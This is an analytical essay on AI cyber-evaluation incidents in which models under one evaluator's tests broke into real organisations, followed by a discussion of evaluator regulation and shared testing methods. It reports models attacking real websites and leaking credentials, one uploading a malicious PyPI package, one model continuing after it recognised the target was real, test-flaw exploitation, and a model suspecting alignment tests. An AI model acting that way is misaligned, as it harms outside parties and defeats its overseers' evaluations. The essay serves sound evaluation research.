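Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, tests whether models could help with cyber attacks. It was called Pattern Labs when it tested OpenAI's o3. Irregular was founded in 2023 and raised $80 million in 2025, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*.

In 2026, models from four of its customers broke into real organisations during its capture-the-flag tests, in which a model attacks a simulated network to find hidden information. The customers announced the break-ins separately.

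| Developer | Public disclosure | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Entered the systems of three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Broke into a real website and used credentials found there |
| Meta | 5 August | Exploited a security flaw in an outside service |
| Google | 18 September | Entered the systems of three companies |

On 18 September, Irregular confirmed that the breaches involving four developers' models were all part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. They had looked like four separate losses of control. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that much of the story is therefore about managing a supplier rather than about what models can do.

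Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how its best-documented mistake happened. Irregular's engineers built a test in which the model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. They invented a name for the company and checked that no real company was using it, but missed a little-known website with the same name. The instructions gave the model the company's name and the addresses of the simulated machines. The test environment also had unintended live internet access.

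In most runs, the model stayed inside the simulation. In a few, it went to the real website and attacked it, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually including an older model for comparison, and it gave different customers' models the same test. One wrongly chosen name and one open connection were therefore enough to affect all of those models, without each developer having to make the same mistake.

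*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found six in which Claude had entered real systems from Irregular's environment or while interacting with it. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, which both Anthropic and Irregular believed.

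Four of the six runs involved the website with the matching name. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it within about an hour. In the remaining run, an unreleased model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

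Irregular says that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures were not materially separate. This doesn't fit well with Anthropic's account, which describes three different fictional scenarios. The matching name explains only the first of Anthropic's incidents, while the unintended internet access made all three possible. Google's three breaches fit the single scenario better. In one, Gemini guessed a password for the real company with the matching name. In the others, it searched the web for that name and found other companies' credentials in public repositories.

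The parties also give different accounts of who was responsible. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the two companies, and said that either could have found it earlier by checking the connection or reading the records more carefully. Irregular admits missing the name and blames most of the problems on its internet controls. It has a commercial interest in presenting the affair as one small fault that it has fixed, and its customers have an interest in blaming Irregular.

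The fault was also hard to find. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's rate was six incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, though its total may include runs from other evaluators' tests. At that rate, someone reading 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had only a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Comparing scores would not have revealed the fault, because so few runs could hardly change them. Irregular's tests usually take 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to read transcripts, and its monitoring tools could not easily distinguish a real attack from thousands of simulated ones.

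Anthropic found the problem by searching old records for a kind of failure that another developer had just reported. Sharing a supplier, Irregular, then helped because one warning could reach all its customers. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Meta also learned of its breach from Irregular. The public waited much longer for the full picture, because Google's announcement came seven weeks after Anthropic's.

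Irregular argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any model's abilities or behaviour, because the website had poor security and most leading models could have broken in. This argument is reasonable for abilities but less so for behaviour. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the website was real but kept attacking. Anthropic's unreleased model stopped when it realised that its target was real, and Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. The comparison is weak because the models faced different situations, but a configuration mistake doesn't explain why a model would carry on after noticing the mistake.

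The four disclosures therefore provide much less than four independent pieces of evidence about AI models, but they are strong evidence that several developers at once can miss a fault in one evaluator's set-up.

### What the new rules standardise

American lawmakers have begun to regulate AI evaluators, and OpenAI has written its own guidance. The table's entries for the three pieces of legislation follow the summary by Kalkar and colleagues.

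| Rule | Status | Evaluator's qualifications | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Expertise and independence | Evaluators must document their own |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Competence and financial independence from developers | None mentioned |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Licence through the Department of Commerce | The federal testing center, CAISI, would develop frameworks and standards |
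| OpenAI's playbook | Company guidance, May 2026 | None | Codex baseline for tests of OpenAI models' capabilities |

Three state laws on AI evaluation mainly regulate who may evaluate and when, so two qualified evaluators could examine the same model in completely different ways. Under SB 813, organisations that want to be "independent verification organizations" must obtain an official designation by 2028, but developers don't have to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. SB 315 requires large developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028.

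The FRONTIER AI Act is the most likely of the three to standardise methods. It would require very large developers to be assessed every six months. If licensed evaluators had to follow the government's frameworks, a gap in those frameworks could affect every assessment in the country. If the frameworks were optional, evaluators might still use them to avoid risking their licences.

Even laws that don't prescribe methods can narrow what evaluators look for. SB 315 and the FRONTIER AI Act focus on catastrophic risks. An evaluator could satisfy them without checking whether a model gives bad medical advice in Swahili, since that probably wouldn't count as a catastrophe. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

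OpenAI's playbook is mostly about reporting. OpenAI asks evaluators to state what claim they are testing, which harness and tools they used, how much computing power the model had, and how they checked that the result was valid. None of this requires evaluators to run the same tests. The Codex baseline sets part of the method, though evaluators can add their own. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a common harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. Sharing a harness would make conditions nominally equal but could favour OpenAI's models, just as Anthropic's software for handling tools suited Claude when the two companies tested each other's models.

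Other standards are similarly loose about methods. AEF-1 covers evaluators' working conditions. Unusually, Ohio's proposed HB 628 would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods become obsolete. This could stop evaluators from running an old test forever, but they might replace it with whatever everyone else is using.

### Why common methods are still useful

Without common methods, people can mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. OpenAI reported scores on SWE-bench Verified from 477 of its 500 programming problems, while Anthropic used all 500 in several releases. A model that solved 80% of the 477 could score from 76% to 81% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23, which is enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

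Running the same test also exposes mistakes, as Singapore's institute discovered when other institutes' scores on the maths test differed from its own. Sharing software saves money, because a small academic group can use Inspect instead of writing its own. If every evaluator had to build its own tools, many would have little money left for testing.

A shared method can't expose a gap in the test itself, because the evaluators' scores will agree despite the gap. Their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that they could have reached different results.

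It therefore makes sense to use common methods for part of the work. Each evaluator could run a short shared test, check that its score matches the others', and spend the remaining time on its own approach. A matching score would show that the evaluator can run a standard test competently, so an unusual result from its own test would be harder to dismiss as a bug.

### Remedies for convergence

Brundage and colleagues want audits to follow a standard process that leaves auditors free to choose methods, define their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected. Evaluators have tried parts of this. METR's report on GPT-5.4 gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours when it counted successes that came from exploiting flaws in the test, and about six hours when it excluded them. Because METR explained the adjustment, readers could see how much the result depended on it.

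Apollo's report on GPT-5.5 would have looked more reassuring if it had included only the scores. The model answered correctly even when it had reason to think that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of those samples it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested.

Standard reporting shows when evaluators are converging on the same methods, though it doesn't make them use different ones. If every report named the harness, the judge and the source of the tasks, a funder could see that the last four evaluations had all used the same judge and pay for one that didn't. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that evaluators submit a plan before testing, much as medical researchers register trials, and separate planned tests from later exploration in the report.

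Evaluators already use private test sets. OpenAI's playbook recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, so that a model can't have learned the answers in training. Gray Swan keeps most of its successful attacks private. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also keeps outsiders from spotting mistakes, as with FrontierMath. Two evaluators can also write very similar private tests without knowing it. Irregular ran its own scenarios rather than a public benchmark, but four developers still shared the faults in those scenarios.

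Rotation means moving a developer to a new evaluator after a fixed period, or sharing assignments among several qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues recommend rotation or competitive selection, and Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. For AI, these are still proposals. Rotation would make evaluators less dependent on one customer and occasionally bring in a different approach, but each new evaluator would need time to learn the developer's systems. Rotation would also do little about blind spots if the new evaluator used the same harness, judge and public tasks. Requiring at least one evaluator in each round to use a different harness and different tasks would address that problem more directly.

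Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund that would set aside money for new evaluators and methods through open, time-limited grants. No such fund exists yet. The grants would cover reusable methods, available to everyone on equal terms. That is fair to smaller evaluators, but a successful new method would soon become another common one, so the fund would have to keep paying for new ones.

Their proposals also have opposing effects. They want a standards body to approve testing methods, and to make validated methods a condition of designation once enough exist. This would keep out poor tests, including ones that raise false alarms, but it would also favour established methods, because a new method has no track record when an evaluator first tries it. The standards body could avoid this by allowing unapproved methods if evaluators labelled the results as exploratory.

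Kalkar and colleagues also suggest borrowing a practice from forensic science, where laboratories sometimes receive test samples mixed in with ordinary casework. An administrator could occasionally send AI evaluators a model with a known hidden flaw, without telling them which assignment it was. If five evaluators missed the same flaw, the administrator would have direct evidence of a shared blind spot and could look for what they had in common. AuditBench similarly tested an AI investigator on 56 altered models, but the investigator was told to look for a hidden behaviour.
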